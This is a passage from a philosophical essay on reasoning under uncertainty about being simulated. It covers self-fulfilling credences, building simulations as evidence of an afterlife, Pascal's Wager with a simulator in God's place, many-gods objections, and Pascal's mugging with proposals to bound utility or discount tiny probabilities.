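An invented example gives Ruth a problem like Bob's. Suppose that everyone, simulated or not, has the same credence x in being simulated, and that simulators run 3x simulated people for every unsimulated one. Everyone knows this rule. If a person's credence should equal the share of people who are simulated, then x must satisfy:

x = 3x / (1 + 3x)

One solution is x = 0. For any other, 1 + 3x must equal 3, so x = 2/3. If everyone is certain that they are unsimulated, the simulators create nobody and everyone is right. If everyone has a credence of 2/3 that they are simulated, there are two simulated people for every unsimulated one, so this credence is also correct.

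| Shared credence | Simulated people per unsimulated person | Share of people simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 73% |

Suppose people start with a credence of 0.1. They work out that 23% of people would then be simulated and raise their credence to 0.23. If the simulators respond to each new figure, the share rises to 41%, then 55%, then 62%, and continues towards two thirds. If people start at 0.9, it falls towards two thirds instead. A credence of 2/3 is stable because credences slightly above or below it move back towards it. Zero is unstable because a very small credence roughly triples at each step.

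This stability matters only if people keep revising their credences and the simulators keep responding. The simulators might instead look once at what people in their own past believed. If the shared credence was 0.1, 23% of people are simulated, and the share rises no further.

Ruth could choose between 0 and 2/3 if she had evidence of what other people believe. She is one person among billions, so her own credence hardly affects how many people the simulators create. If a reliable survey showed that everyone else had a credence of 2/3, or that everyone else was certain of not being simulated, she should agree with them. But if everyone is still deciding and reasons exactly as she does, she has no survey to consult. Then 0 and 2/3 both fit her evidence and pass Konek and Levinstein's test, while 0.1 fails it.

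A credence of 0 is more accurate than one of 2/3, because everyone with a credence of 0 is exactly right, whereas a credence of 2/3 has an expected squared error of 2/9. On Konek and Levinstein's view, this might be a reason to bring about a world where nobody believes in simulations, but it is no evidence that Ruth lives in one. The argument for 2/3 is that a credence of 0 is unstable, since hardly anyone could be entitled to complete certainty that they aren't simulated, and a slight doubt is enough to start their credence rising towards 2/3.

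However, the climb depends on Ruth's certainty that the simulators exist and follow the rule. Suppose everyone gives this a credence of only r, and thinks there are no simulations otherwise. Under halfing, the condition becomes:

x = r · 3x / (1 + 3x)

The only nonzero solution is x = r − 1/3, which is 1/6 when r is 1/2. For the same r, thirding gives 1/3 because it puts extra weight on the possibility with more people in it. If r is below 1/3, neither rule has a positive solution, and zero becomes stable because a small doubt shrinks at each step. A belief that would support itself if people were sure of the simulators' habits may therefore get no support when they are only guessing.

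Simulators might also prefer to create people who doubt that they are simulated. If everyone shared a credence x in being simulated, and simulators ran 3(1 − x) simulated people for every unsimulated one, the only consistent value of x would be about 0.57. If they instead ran three when x was below 1/2 and none otherwise, no value would be consistent, because people with a credence below 1/2 should be 75% confident that they are simulated, and people with a credence of 1/2 or more should be certain that they are not. Hanson's simulators could produce a similar problem if they ended worlds whose inhabitants were convinced they were simulated early enough to prevent most simulated people from existing.

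### Games whose payoffs depend on beliefs

The economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed psychological game theory in 1989 to deal with payoffs that depend on what people believe as well as what they do. In one of their examples, a woman is deciding whether to send a friend flowers or chocolates. She enjoys surprising him, so she would rather send whichever he doesn't expect.

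In an equilibrium of such a game, each player does what is best for them given their beliefs, and all the players' beliefs match what the players actually do. The woman cannot be certain to send flowers in equilibrium, because her friend would then expect them and she would want to switch to the other gift. In the only equilibrium, she sends each gift with probability one half and he expects exactly that.

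The second condition prevents players from choosing a belief for its payoff. Suppose the simulators in the invented example also pay 100 to every simulated person whose credence is at least 0.6. The consistent credences are still 0 and 2/3. Everyone would prefer to be in the situation where the consistent credence is 2/3, because the expected prize there is about 67, compared with nothing where it is 0. But the prize isn't evidence that they are in that situation. A credence of 0.9 would also qualify for the prize, but it would be mistaken, since only 73% of people would then be simulated.

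Geanakoplos and his colleagues proved that a psychological game with a finite set of actions has an equilibrium if its payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. The rule that produced no consistent credence isn't continuous, because the simulators' response jumps from three people to none. If the response fell steeply but smoothly around 1/2, there would be a consistent credence close to 1/2.

Requiring correct beliefs is reasonable for people who have played a game often enough to know what to expect, but Ruth has never observed a simulator. She can use the theory to work out which beliefs would be consistent with each other if simulators behaved in a certain way, but she still has to judge how likely that behavior is.

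### Building simulations to improve one's prospects

In Bostrom's formula, the share of people who are simulated depends on how many civilizations survive and choose to run simulations. What our civilization does is some evidence about what others do. In 2015, a contributor to an internet forum proposed using this link to give people hope of an afterlife. We would build simulations whose inhabitants lived ordinary lives without knowing they were simulated. After death, they would enter a long and pleasant afterlife with people they had lost. The inhabitants would be new people, so nobody would need to reconstruct the dead.

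If civilizations like ours usually build such simulations, most people in our position may be living in one. Our success in building them would then be a sign that we have an afterlife ahead of us, and that our dead relatives have already reached it. The proposal compares the builders with one-boxers in Newcomb's problem and with Calvinists who act as the saved would, though God has already decided who is saved. Its purely illustrative credences in being simulated rise from 1% for someone who has just learned of the simulation argument to 20% once the simulations are ready and 50% when people switch them on.

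Suppose Ruth decides whether her civilization will build simulations with an afterlife. Her credence that she is in one herself will be 0.5 if she builds them and 0.1 if she does not. The afterlife is worth 10 to her, and building the simulations lowers her payoff by 1. Under EDT, building raises the expected value of her own afterlife from 0.1 × 10 = 1 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. This gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 1, so she should build. Under CDT, the chance q that she is in such a simulation is the same whatever she does. Building is worth 10q − 1 and not building is worth 10q, so she should not build.

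CDT could recommend one-boxing when Newcomb's predictor simulated Ruth, because her choice might then determine what was in the real box. Here, if Ruth is simulated, someone built her world before she decided, so her decision can't affect whether she is simulated. Under CDT, the effects of building on the people she creates still count, and the proposal includes their welfare as a separate reason to build.

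CDT would also count a reward for building. The proposal's author imagined simulators who punish worlds that fail to create such afterlives, and others might grant an afterlife only to worlds that create them. If Ruth has a credence of 0.1 that her simulators are of the second kind, the expected reward for building is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the cost. This is a case of belief as weight, because her credence multiplies the reward.

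Evidence of this kind can also make building simulations a bad idea. Suppose Ruth's project would run simulations that stop before their inhabitants retire, and that going ahead would raise her credence that she is in one from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected value of her pension would fall from 90 to 50, so she would choose the trip, worth 60, instead. Under EDT, going ahead lowers her expected payoff by 30, even before she pays for any computers.

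In practice, Ruth would not decide for her whole civilization. To justify a cost of 1, her own decision would have to raise her credence by more than 10 percentage points, which is a lot to learn from one person's choice. She may also already know how many people want to build such simulations and why. If so, as in the tablet example, she learns little from her decision that she had not already learned from her motives. She would learn more if the simulations worked, since that would show they are possible. A follower of CDT should take that evidence just as seriously, no matter who built the simulations, but would not build them to get it.

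### Objections to the proposal

The proposal depends only on the claim that a civilization's choices are evidence about what similar civilizations do. Some readers objected that believing in an afterlife, or wanting one, cannot make it real, which is true but doesn't contradict that claim. One reader accepted the claim but thought widespread enthusiasm would justify at most a tiny increase in credence, because civilizations might collapse, never have enough computing power, or prefer to use it for something else. Another pointed out that a very small credence would still be very small after a tenfold increase.

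A different objection was that if simulations with long afterlives were common, we should expect to be in the afterlife already. Suppose an ordinary life lasts 80 years and the afterlife 8,000. If Ruth is in such a simulation, only 1 in 101 of her years belongs to her ordinary life. If she starts with even odds of being in one and treats her present year as a random draw from her whole existence, finding herself in an ordinary life reduces those odds to 1 to 101. Her credence falls from 50% to about 1%, and the expected value of the afterlife falls from 5 to about 0.1, which is now less than the cost of building.

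Lewis's version of halfing supports this calculation if we treat each year as a position Ruth might occupy. Thirding does not, because it first gives the simulation 101 times as much weight for its extra years, which exactly cancels the later reduction. Later halfers such as Halpern and Meacham would also stay at 50%, since both possibilities contain an ordinary life like hers. Their answer seems better, because everyone who reaches the afterlife has already lived an ordinary life, so Ruth would have her current experiences whether or not an afterlife follows.

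Readers also asked why anyone able to create a paradise would first put people through a world like ours. In the proposal, the simulated lives provide evidence about the builders' own situation only if the builders cannot tell those lives from their own. If Ruth gave the people she creates only the paradise, she would spare them illness and bereavement, but she would know that she was not one of them, so creating them would bring her no gain under EDT. To get evidence of an afterlife for herself, she would have to make other people suffer as she does.

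One sympathetic reader took the idea further. Suppose a woman will lose her job tomorrow unless a 1-in-1,000 event occurs. She could arrange to run millions of simulations of herself as she is today, and have the event occur in all of them. She would then conclude that she is almost certainly in one of these simulations and will keep her job. Yet the unsimulated woman is as likely to lose her job as before, and has also paid for the simulations. She expects to keep her job only because millions of other women with her memories will keep theirs.

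The afterlife proposal has the same feature. Suppose that under a policy of building, each unsimulated builder creates one simulated person, who also loses 1 on a project of her own that never runs. The unsimulated builder ends up with −1 and the simulated one with 10 − 1 = 9. Without the policy, there would be one person with 0. The policy raises the average from 0 to 4 and the total from 0 to 8, but the only person who would have existed anyway is worse off. Someone choosing the policy in advance therefore has to decide whether creating a happy person counts as a benefit. If it does, she has a reason to build even if she is certain she is not simulated.

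## Pascal's Wager with a simulator in place of God

A simulated afterlife could also be a reward. Ruth might try to earn one from whoever runs her world by believing what that simulator wants her to believe. Pascal's Wager has this form, with God as the one who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets it out in three premises:

1. The payoffs are those in the table below, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.
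2. Rationality requires everyone to give God's existence a positive probability.
3. Rationality requires everyone to choose the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means living in a way that fosters belief, through habits like those Pascal recommended. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God is worth ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God is worth f₂ × p + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. So someone who thinks the chance that God exists is one in a billion has to wager for God, just like someone who thinks it is one in two.

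The second premise is easier to accept if a simulator takes God's place. Some atheists give God a probability of 0 because they think an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is a contradiction. A simulator needs none of these qualities, and Ruth already has a credence of 10% in being simulated, so she can hardly rule out a simulator who rewards belief. The first premise is harder to accept, because a simulator presumably has limited energy and computing power and can give only a finite reward. This may not weaken the argument, though, since the infinite reward causes a serious problem for Pascal's own version.

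### Why an infinite reward is a problem

Hájek (2003) argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that Pascal's conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Suppose you toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does a plan to wager for God only if a die lands on 6, or only if your lottery ticket wins.

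The problem also applies to acts unrelated to religion. If you ignore the Wager and have a beer, there is still some chance that you will end up believing in God, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. The same is true even if you take up devil worship. Every act therefore has the same infinite expected utility, and the third premise gives you no reason to prefer wagering for God to having a beer.

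The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Bradley Monton's reply that someone who gets tails is back where he started, so he has the same reason to toss the coin again, and sooner or later it will land heads. But another philosopher, Robertson, points out that not every gamble works like this. If a person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and wagers for God only when he rolls a 1, there is an even chance that he never will.

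A finite reward removes the tie. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator will give Ruth a reward worth 10,000 for believing, and that believing would lose her 30. Believing is then worth 0.01 × 10,000 − 30 = 70. Believing only if a coin lands heads is worth 35, and believing only if a die lands on 6 is worth about 12. Having a beer, with a one in a thousand chance of becoming a believer anyway, is worth 0.07. Hájek notes the irony that a large enough finite reward can make it irrational not to wager for God, although an infinite one cannot.

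However, the probability now matters. If the chance of the reward were 0.1% instead of 1%, believing would be worth 10 − 30 = −20. Hájek avoids this in his finite version of the Wager by making the reward large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God any finite chance. Ruth cannot assume that a simulator has the resources to offer a reward large enough to offset her doubts. She should believe only if the chance of the reward is greater than the loss from believing divided by the size of the reward, which here is 0.3%.

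Duncan reports in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that Hájek rejects the idea of Pascal's God giving a finite reward, because a perfect being would not settle for giving less than it could. This objection doesn't apply to a simulator, since we need not assume that simulators are perfect.

Ruth may not be able to rule out infinite rewards. The simulator's world might have different physics, with no limit on computing, and if she gives any positive probability to an infinite reward, all her acts are tied again. She then needs a way to compare infinite rewards. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, point out that anyone would prefer an eternity of ecstasy to an eternity of moderate happiness, although both add up to infinity. They suggest multiplying the happiness per day by the probability of getting it, and comparing the totals over longer and longer periods. Tossing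 a coin to decide whether to believe halves the probability, so it comes out worse than believing outright.

In an example of the method, a man called Peter gives 50% of his credence to atheism and divides the rest among seven simplified religious views. Over 100 years, atheism has the highest expected value. Over 100 trillion years Buddhism does, and over unlimited time Islam does, although Peter gives it only 3%. If simulators provided the afterlives, Peter's best choice would depend on how long their computers could run. A limit of 100 years would favour atheism, but he has no way to find out the limit.

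### Gods who reward something else

The Wager considers only one God. In 1746 Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way, and later critics have invented gods who reward people for all sorts of things. The strong form of this many-gods objection, which Duncan calls ambitious, relies on a god who saves only people who believe in no god. If such a god has any chance of existing, disbelief also has infinite expected utility, so the Wager gives no reason to believe.

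Duncan thinks this doesn't follow, and gives the example of an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and another wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, the tickets have the same expected utility, but it would be absurd not to prefer the first. Any theory that explains this preference will also favour the more probable god. Jackson and Rogers likewise think that a god who rewards atheists should influence only people who find that god probable enough. They add that people have to ignore endless possibilities in every decision, so invented gods are no special problem for the Wager.

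The modest form of the objection accepts that probabilities matter. Duncan replaces infinity with H, a finite number as large as one likes. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than disbelief if:

p_c − p_s > f_a / H

Here p_c is the probability of a god who saves only Christians, p_s is the probability of a god who saves only nonbelievers, and f_a combines all the ordinary gains and losses. Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is almost zero, so even a tiny difference between p_c and p_s determines which choice is better.

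Duncan argues that nobody can tell which god is more probable. He thinks scripture is evidence, though very weak, for the god who saves Christians. On the other side, he argues that it would be unjust to exclude anyone from salvation for an innocent belief, but less unjust to reward people for respecting a lack of evidence than for ignoring it. Because both gods would be unjust, he puts the probability of each well below 1%. Any difference between the two would be a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and people cannot judge probabilities that finely.

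Duncan's moral argument depends on God being good, so it doesn't apply to simulators, who may be selfish or cruel. He considers flawed gods and grants that they need not care about injustice. But he points out that scripture describes a perfect God, so it doesn't support the existence of a flawed one. He concludes that there is no reason to think a flawed god who favours Christians is more likely than one who favours sceptics.

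### Whether Ruth can exclude the rivals

A defender of the Wager might try to rule out invented gods altogether. Jeff Jordan proposes ignoring those with no living tradition behind them. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, replies that tradition is a poor guide, since people believed for centuries that demons spread disease, and that appealing to it will not persuade atheists. It would also exclude every simulator, because no long tradition supports any of them. Pasternack instead proposes four constraints that he thinks anyone who takes the Wager seriously already accepts:

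- **Stability:** A god must treat everyone who makes the same choice alike. Tricksters such as the Norse god Loki do not, so nobody can fill in their payoffs.
- **Outcome plurality:** The choice must make a difference. A god who saves everyone gives people no reason to choose one belief over another.
- **Anti-skepticism:** Believing in the god must not undermine the reasoning that led to the belief. This excludes a demon who makes people miscalculate.
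- **Practical reason:** The god must not make eternal happiness depend on something trivial, such as wearing purple slippers indoors. Pasternack bases this on Kant's view that practical reason presupposes a just universe, in which happiness matches moral worth.

A trickster who tosses a coin to decide whether to reward Ruth is worth the same to her whether she believes or not, and so is a simulator who rewards everyone. She can therefore leave both out of the comparison without a special rule. The constraint against scepticism does not exclude a simulator who rewards disbelief, because a simulator can do that without interfering with anyone's arithmetic.

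The Kantian constraint might exclude that simulator, but it would equally exclude one who rewards belief, because neither wearing purple slippers nor having a credence of 0.9 in being simulated is a moral achievement. There is also little reason to expect a simulator to be just, even if Kant was right that people must hope for justice from the universe as a whole.

Pasternack rejects the demon and the god of purple slippers because nobody could sensibly choose to believe in them. But Ruth only has to remain a disbeliever to collect from a simulator who pays disbelievers, and she can do that without believing in the simulator. As Duncan says of the god who favours sceptics, a nonbeliever only has to grant some chance that such a god exists. Even if no one could choose to believe in that god, the chance that it exists still lowers the value of choosing another.

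### Two simulators with opposite rewards

Suppose one kind of simulator would pay Ruth R for believing that she is simulated, and another would pay her R for disbelieving it. Let p₁ be her credence that her world has a simulator of the first kind, p₂ her credence that it has one of the second kind, and C the cost of believing. Compared with disbelieving, believing is worth:

(p₁ − p₂)·R − C

Let R be 1,000 and C be 10. If p₁ is 3% and p₂ is 1%, believing is worth 20 − 10 = 10. If p₂ rises to 2.5%, it is worth 5 − 10 = −5. She should believe only if p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than C/R, or one percentage point. If simulators who reward disbelief give rewards twice as large, they need only half the probability to offset those who reward belief.

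This is Duncan's inequality with a limited reward, and the limit makes Ruth's problem easier. With his enormous H, a difference of a billionth between p₁ and p₂ could change what she should do, but with a prize of 1,000 she can ignore any difference smaller than one percentage point. If she is sure that p₁ is below 1%, she should not believe, whatever p₂ is.

If p₁ could be higher than that, she needs some evidence about which kind of simulator is more likely, such as evidence about the simulator's aims. Greene's researchers would lose their results if the people they simulated found out, so they have a reason to prefer disbelief, whereas a simulator who wants to be worshipped has a reason to prefer belief. But a simulator can prefer a belief without rewarding it. A researcher who wants people to stay ignorant can leave them alone, and has no need to give each of them an afterlife.

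The same problem limits what Ruth can learn from today's simulations. People use them to study the weather, train pilots and play games, and hardly anyone rewards a simulated character for its opinions. If future simulators are like us, both p₁ and p₂ should be low, but the analogy gives her much less reason to think that one is higher than the other.

A message from the simulator could be better evidence, but only if one kind of simulator is more likely to send it than the other. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 1%, and a voice tells Ruth that believers will receive 1,000. A simulator who rewards belief has a 90% chance of sending this message, and one who rewards disbelief has a 10% chance of sending it, as a test of gullibility. If neither kind exists, Ruth still has a 1% chance of hearing it because of a hoax or a hallucination. After hearing it, she should raise p₁ to about 45% and p₂ to about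 5%, so believing is worth about 394.

Now suppose each kind of simulator would send the message with 50% probability. Her credence that one of them runs her world still rises from 2% to about 51%, but p₁ and p₂ are now equal, at about 25% each, so believing is worth −10, as it was before she heard the voice. Dr. Evil did not have this problem, because he knew his message was reliable.

### Whether ignorance makes the chances equal

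Ruth's lack of evidence either way may not justify setting p₁ equal to p₂, which would make the prizes cancel and leave only the cost of believing. Pascal seems to make a similar move when he treats God's existence as a coin toss because reason cannot settle it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that complete ignorance should be represented by equal probabilities. Without further restriction, that rule can give absurd results, such as an even chance of winning a lottery because one either wins or does not.

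Equal shares also depend on how Ruth lists the possibilities. She could divide simulators into those who reward belief and those who reward disbelief, and give each group half the probability. But she could also split the second group into those who reward people for confidently rejecting the idea and those who reward people for never having thought about it. Equal shares would then give belief a third of the probability. She cannot use Elga's indifference principle to choose between these lists, because it does not apply across different worlds.

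Duncan claims only that nobody can tell which probability is higher. This is easier to defend than the claim that they are equal, but it doesn't imply that the prizes cancel. Following Weatherson, Ruth might represent her ignorance by letting p₁ and p₂ each take any value from 0 to 2%. Believing could then be worth anything from −30 to 10, so her ignorance doesn't settle what to do. If she could limit each probability to 1%, the range would be from −20 to 0, and believing could never be better than disbelieving. An upper limit on p₁ is therefore more useful to her than assuming that the two are equal.

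### From the simulation argument to heaven

A simulator might also reward an ordinary religious belief. In the LessWrong post *Pascal's wager re-examined*, Goetz uses this idea to argue for Christianity, although he is not a Christian. He imagines that someone is running our world as a game, has entered it as a religious figure, and will provide the heaven that this figure promised. He estimates the probability of each step, given the ones before it, and multiplies the estimates. A sceptical commenter offered much lower figures, most of them as upper limits.

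| Step | Goetz | Sceptical commenter |
|---|---|---|
| We are in a simulation | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| It is for entertainment (for the commenter, religious purposes) | 0.5 | 0.00000001 |
| The simulator wants glory inside it | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| The simulator uses Christianity for this | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The simulator keeps the promise of an afterlife | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All five | 0.0062 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Goetz assumes that the afterlife would provide at least 99% of a believer's total utility, which makes it worth at least 99 ordinary lifetimes. If it is worth exactly 99, and being a Christian reduces the value of an ordinary life by a tenth, then the chance of heaven is worth 0.0062 × 99 = 0.61 lifetimes, about six times the loss. The argument therefore fails if the true probability is less than about a sixth of his figure of 0.0062.

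His first step alone could account for that. He says that anyone who accepts the simulation argument should be more than 99% confident of being simulated, but being simulated is only one of Bostrom's three alternatives. With Ruth's credence of 10%, the chance of heaven is worth about 0.06 lifetimes, which is less than what the wager requires giving up.

Goetz supports the figure for entertainment by comparing roughly a billion home computers and games consoles with the 4.5 million processor cores in the 100 largest supercomputers of June 2011. One reader objected that simulating a whole world would take an extremely powerful computer, and people do not use their most powerful computers mainly for games. Goetz first put the figure for glory above 0.99, because most games give the player a character, then lowered it to 0.5 after a reader pointed out that the most popular PC games were *The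 Sims* and its sequel, in which players manage a household. Even 0.5 seems high, since wanting to play a racing driver or a soldier is different from wanting to be worshipped.

Among religions, Goetz gives Christianity, Islam and Judaism equal chances and leaves 25% for other possibilities. He accepts that the argument supports Islam as well as Christianity, since he only wants to show that both do better than atheism. A reader replied that players usually prefer to be conquerors, so they would be more likely to choose Alexander or Napoleon than Jesus, and put the chance for Christianity at one in a thousand. Goetz answered that a player would want a character who lasts for the whole game, and that no conqueror has lasted that long.

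The promise of an afterlife is the weakest step, and Goetz admits that his figure of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary. Readers pointed out that players do not keep their characters running after a game ends, and that a heaven would use computing power that could improve the main game. The player also may not have written the program, in which case only the programmer could have included a heaven and would have little reason to reward characters for worshipping somebody else. If Goetz's figure were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the chance of heaven would be worth about 0.006 lifetimes.

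The Bible's promises do not make this step much more probable, because a player who wanted worship would have a reason to promise heaven whether or not there was going to be one.

The calculation also leaves out simulators who would punish the same belief. One reader suggested that a simulator who wanted the game to feel real might punish people who worshipped it because they had worked out that it was running the simulation. Someone persuaded by Goetz's argument would be such a person. If the punishment were as bad as heaven is good, then even accepting all of Goetz's figures, becoming a Christian would be worthwhile only when the chance of punishment was below about 0.0052, and he gives no reason to think it is.

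Goetz defends his method because it lets critics see exactly which numbers to dispute. That is an advantage, but the method does little to narrow the disagreement, since his result is about 12,000 trillion times the sceptical commenter's. With the commenter's figure, heaven would have to be worth 200,000 trillion lifetimes to justify giving up a tenth of a lifetime, and a simulator with finite resources might be unable to provide that.

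## Very small probabilities of very large rewards

Limited resources would keep a simulator's rewards finite, but Ruth doesn't know the limit, so a promised reward could still be large enough to outweigh her doubts about it.

Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside the Matrix, the simulated world of the film, to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation.

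Ruth would naturally refuse because the story is so improbable. One standard way to set probabilities before seeing any evidence is to penalize complicated hypotheses. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. The stranger's story needs a long program because the program has to specify the physics of the outer world and the stranger's mind. If he threatened only 10¹⁰⁰ people, a program of more than 332 bits would bring the expected number of deaths below one. But he can increase the number of victims much faster than the program's length grows. A googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, takes only a few words to describe, but to offset a threat to that many people, the program would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

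*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) contains a version with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back many times its contents. Pascal resists at first by lowering his probability as the promises grow. The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is nearly 100 happy days.

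In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty. Pascal could have kept lowering his probability, and Yudkowsky himself would give a random person less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having the powers the mugger claims. The difficulty begins when the promised reward grows faster than any ordinary penalty for complexity reduces its probability.

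The problem arises even without a mugger. Ruth must give some probability to countless hypotheses on which her smallest act affects enormous numbers of people. Suppose the nth hypothesis has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and stakes of 3ⁿ. The first contributes 1.5 to the expected value of her act, the second 2.25 and the third about 3.4, so the total grows without limit. If every act has a sum like this, expected utility can't rank them.

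Opposite possibilities may not cancel exactly either. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that paying the stranger was as likely to kill people as to save them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Ruth could ignore small differences in probability when the prize was only 1,000, but with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the slightest tendency of strangers to tell the truth would determine her choice.

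### When a large prize is no objection

A large payoff does not by itself make an argument suspect. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complains that people dismiss cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, as a form of Pascal's Wager. They notice that the thousand extra years of life it might give someone would justify the cost even at a tiny probability, and then assume that the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky thinks the Wager fails because its probability really is tiny and because equally improbable gods offer opposite payoffs. He thinks neither problem applies to cryonics, which he considers reasonably likely to work given what neuroscientists know about memory.

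People still make the mistake he described. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* reports that readers called an argument for caring about insects a Pascal's mugging, even though the argument used a credence of 10%.

When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's post in 2013, a commenter objected that the size of the payoff is a problem after all. If utility has no upper limit, someone can always invent a god with a better heaven, and the existing religions are weak evidence for some gods over others, so the payoffs will not cancel. The commenter still accepted that a low but not tiny probability is no reason to dismiss an argument. Both points seem right, and they apply to different cases. Suppose Ruth loses 10 by acting and earns a reward only if some claim about her simulator is true.

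| Credence in the claim | Reward needed to justify a cost of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 10⁵¹ |

At a probability of 1 in 2, the calculation is as ordinary as Ruth's choice between a pension and a trip. At 1 in 100, it resembles insuring a house, and she can reasonably act on it if she has some evidence for the figure and has looked for opposite payoffs. At 1 in 10⁵⁰, she couldn't tell her credence from 1 in 10⁶⁰, which would make the expected reward 10 billion times smaller, and she couldn't rule out a penalty of similar size and probability.

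A substantial credence in being simulated does not justify a substantial credence in every claim about simulators. Bostrom's simulation argument may support Ruth's credence of 10% that she is simulated, but it gives her no reason to think that the man asking for five dollars is in charge of the simulation. If the chance that he is in charge is one in 10³⁰ given that she is simulated, her credence in his story is one in 10³¹.

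### Limiting how much anything can be worth

The stranger's threat has so much influence because its disutility can grow without limit. Suppose Ruth values saving n lives at:

1,000,000·n / (n + 1,000,000)

Saving a million lives then has a value of 500,000, saving a billion has a value of about 999,000, and no number of lives has a value above 1,000,000. If giving up five dollars is a loss of 1 on the same scale, she will refuse the stranger whenever his story has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

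But the limit also affects choices that involve no strange claims. Ruth would rather save a billion lives for certain than take a 99.8% chance of saving a googolplex, because the second option is worth at most 998,000 to her. The value of saving people would also depend on how many others are already safe. Saving the first million lives is worth 500,000 to her. If a billion other people were already safe, saving another million would be worth about 1, the same as her five dollars, even though they would lose as much by dying as the first million.

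A limit is easier to defend for Ruth's own happiness. A trillion years of bliss may not be a trillion times as good as one year, especially if she would have to forget most of it or become a very different sort of creature to enjoy it. She therefore has less reason to do what a stranger asks if he offers her a longer life than if he threatens other people.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) instead recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton argues against always maximizing expected utility because it can make people very likely to end up poor and close to death in pursuit of unlikely prizes. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for the St. Petersburg game. In that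 game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite.

Suppose Ruth ignores any probability below one in a million. She will give the stranger nothing if she thinks his story has a one in two million chance of being true, but if she thinks the chance is two in a million, the threat to a googolplex of people counts in full and she should give him everything she owns. A threshold can also make her careless about common risks. If each of the 30,000 car journeys in her life had a one in two million chance of killing her, she would ignore the risk every time, although her total risk would be about 1.5%.

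She also has to decide what counts as a single possibility. Suppose she gives one chance in 100,000 to simulators who punish people for refusing strangers. She would take them into account as one group, but if she divided them into 1,000 equally likely kinds, each would have one chance in 100 million and she would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that such rules always depend on how a person divides up the possibilities.

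In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers tail discounting, a version that is less exposed to this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the improbable extremes at either end. The deaths of 3↑↑↑↑3 people would be at the worst end of Ruth's ranking, so she would ignore them however she divided up the simulators. An improbable outcome in the middle still counts. Human extinction, for example, would count if she gave reasonable probabilities to both better and worse outcomes.

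Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that tail discounting fails too. Any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices or to cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each exchange and end up with her original option and less money. Cibinel finds that letting the threshold vary with the situation does not help.

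Schwitzgebel decided whether to weed his garden on the basis of a 1% doubt, but he doesn't want to run his life on a chance of one in 10⁵⁰. He imagines a deity who would give him 10⁵⁰ lifetimes of pleasure for raising his arms. He leaves them down partly because deities who would punish him for raising them seem about as likely, and partly because he doubts that the value of pleasure keeps rising in proportion to its quantity. He is also averse to losses, so he might refuse to give up chocolate for life in return for a remote chance of an enormous reward, even if no deity offered the opposite deal.

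The deities are symmetrical only if nothing favours one over another, and the stranger's demand is some evidence about what he would do. Loss aversion still applies without that symmetry, but it depends on what a person counts as already hers. If Ruth had set aside five dollars to give away, she might not regard handing it to the stranger as a loss. Schwitzgebel adds that below some probability he might reasonably refuse any substantial loss, whatever the prize. This is another threshold, so he would have to say where it lies and what falls below it.

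### What it costs to reject fanaticism

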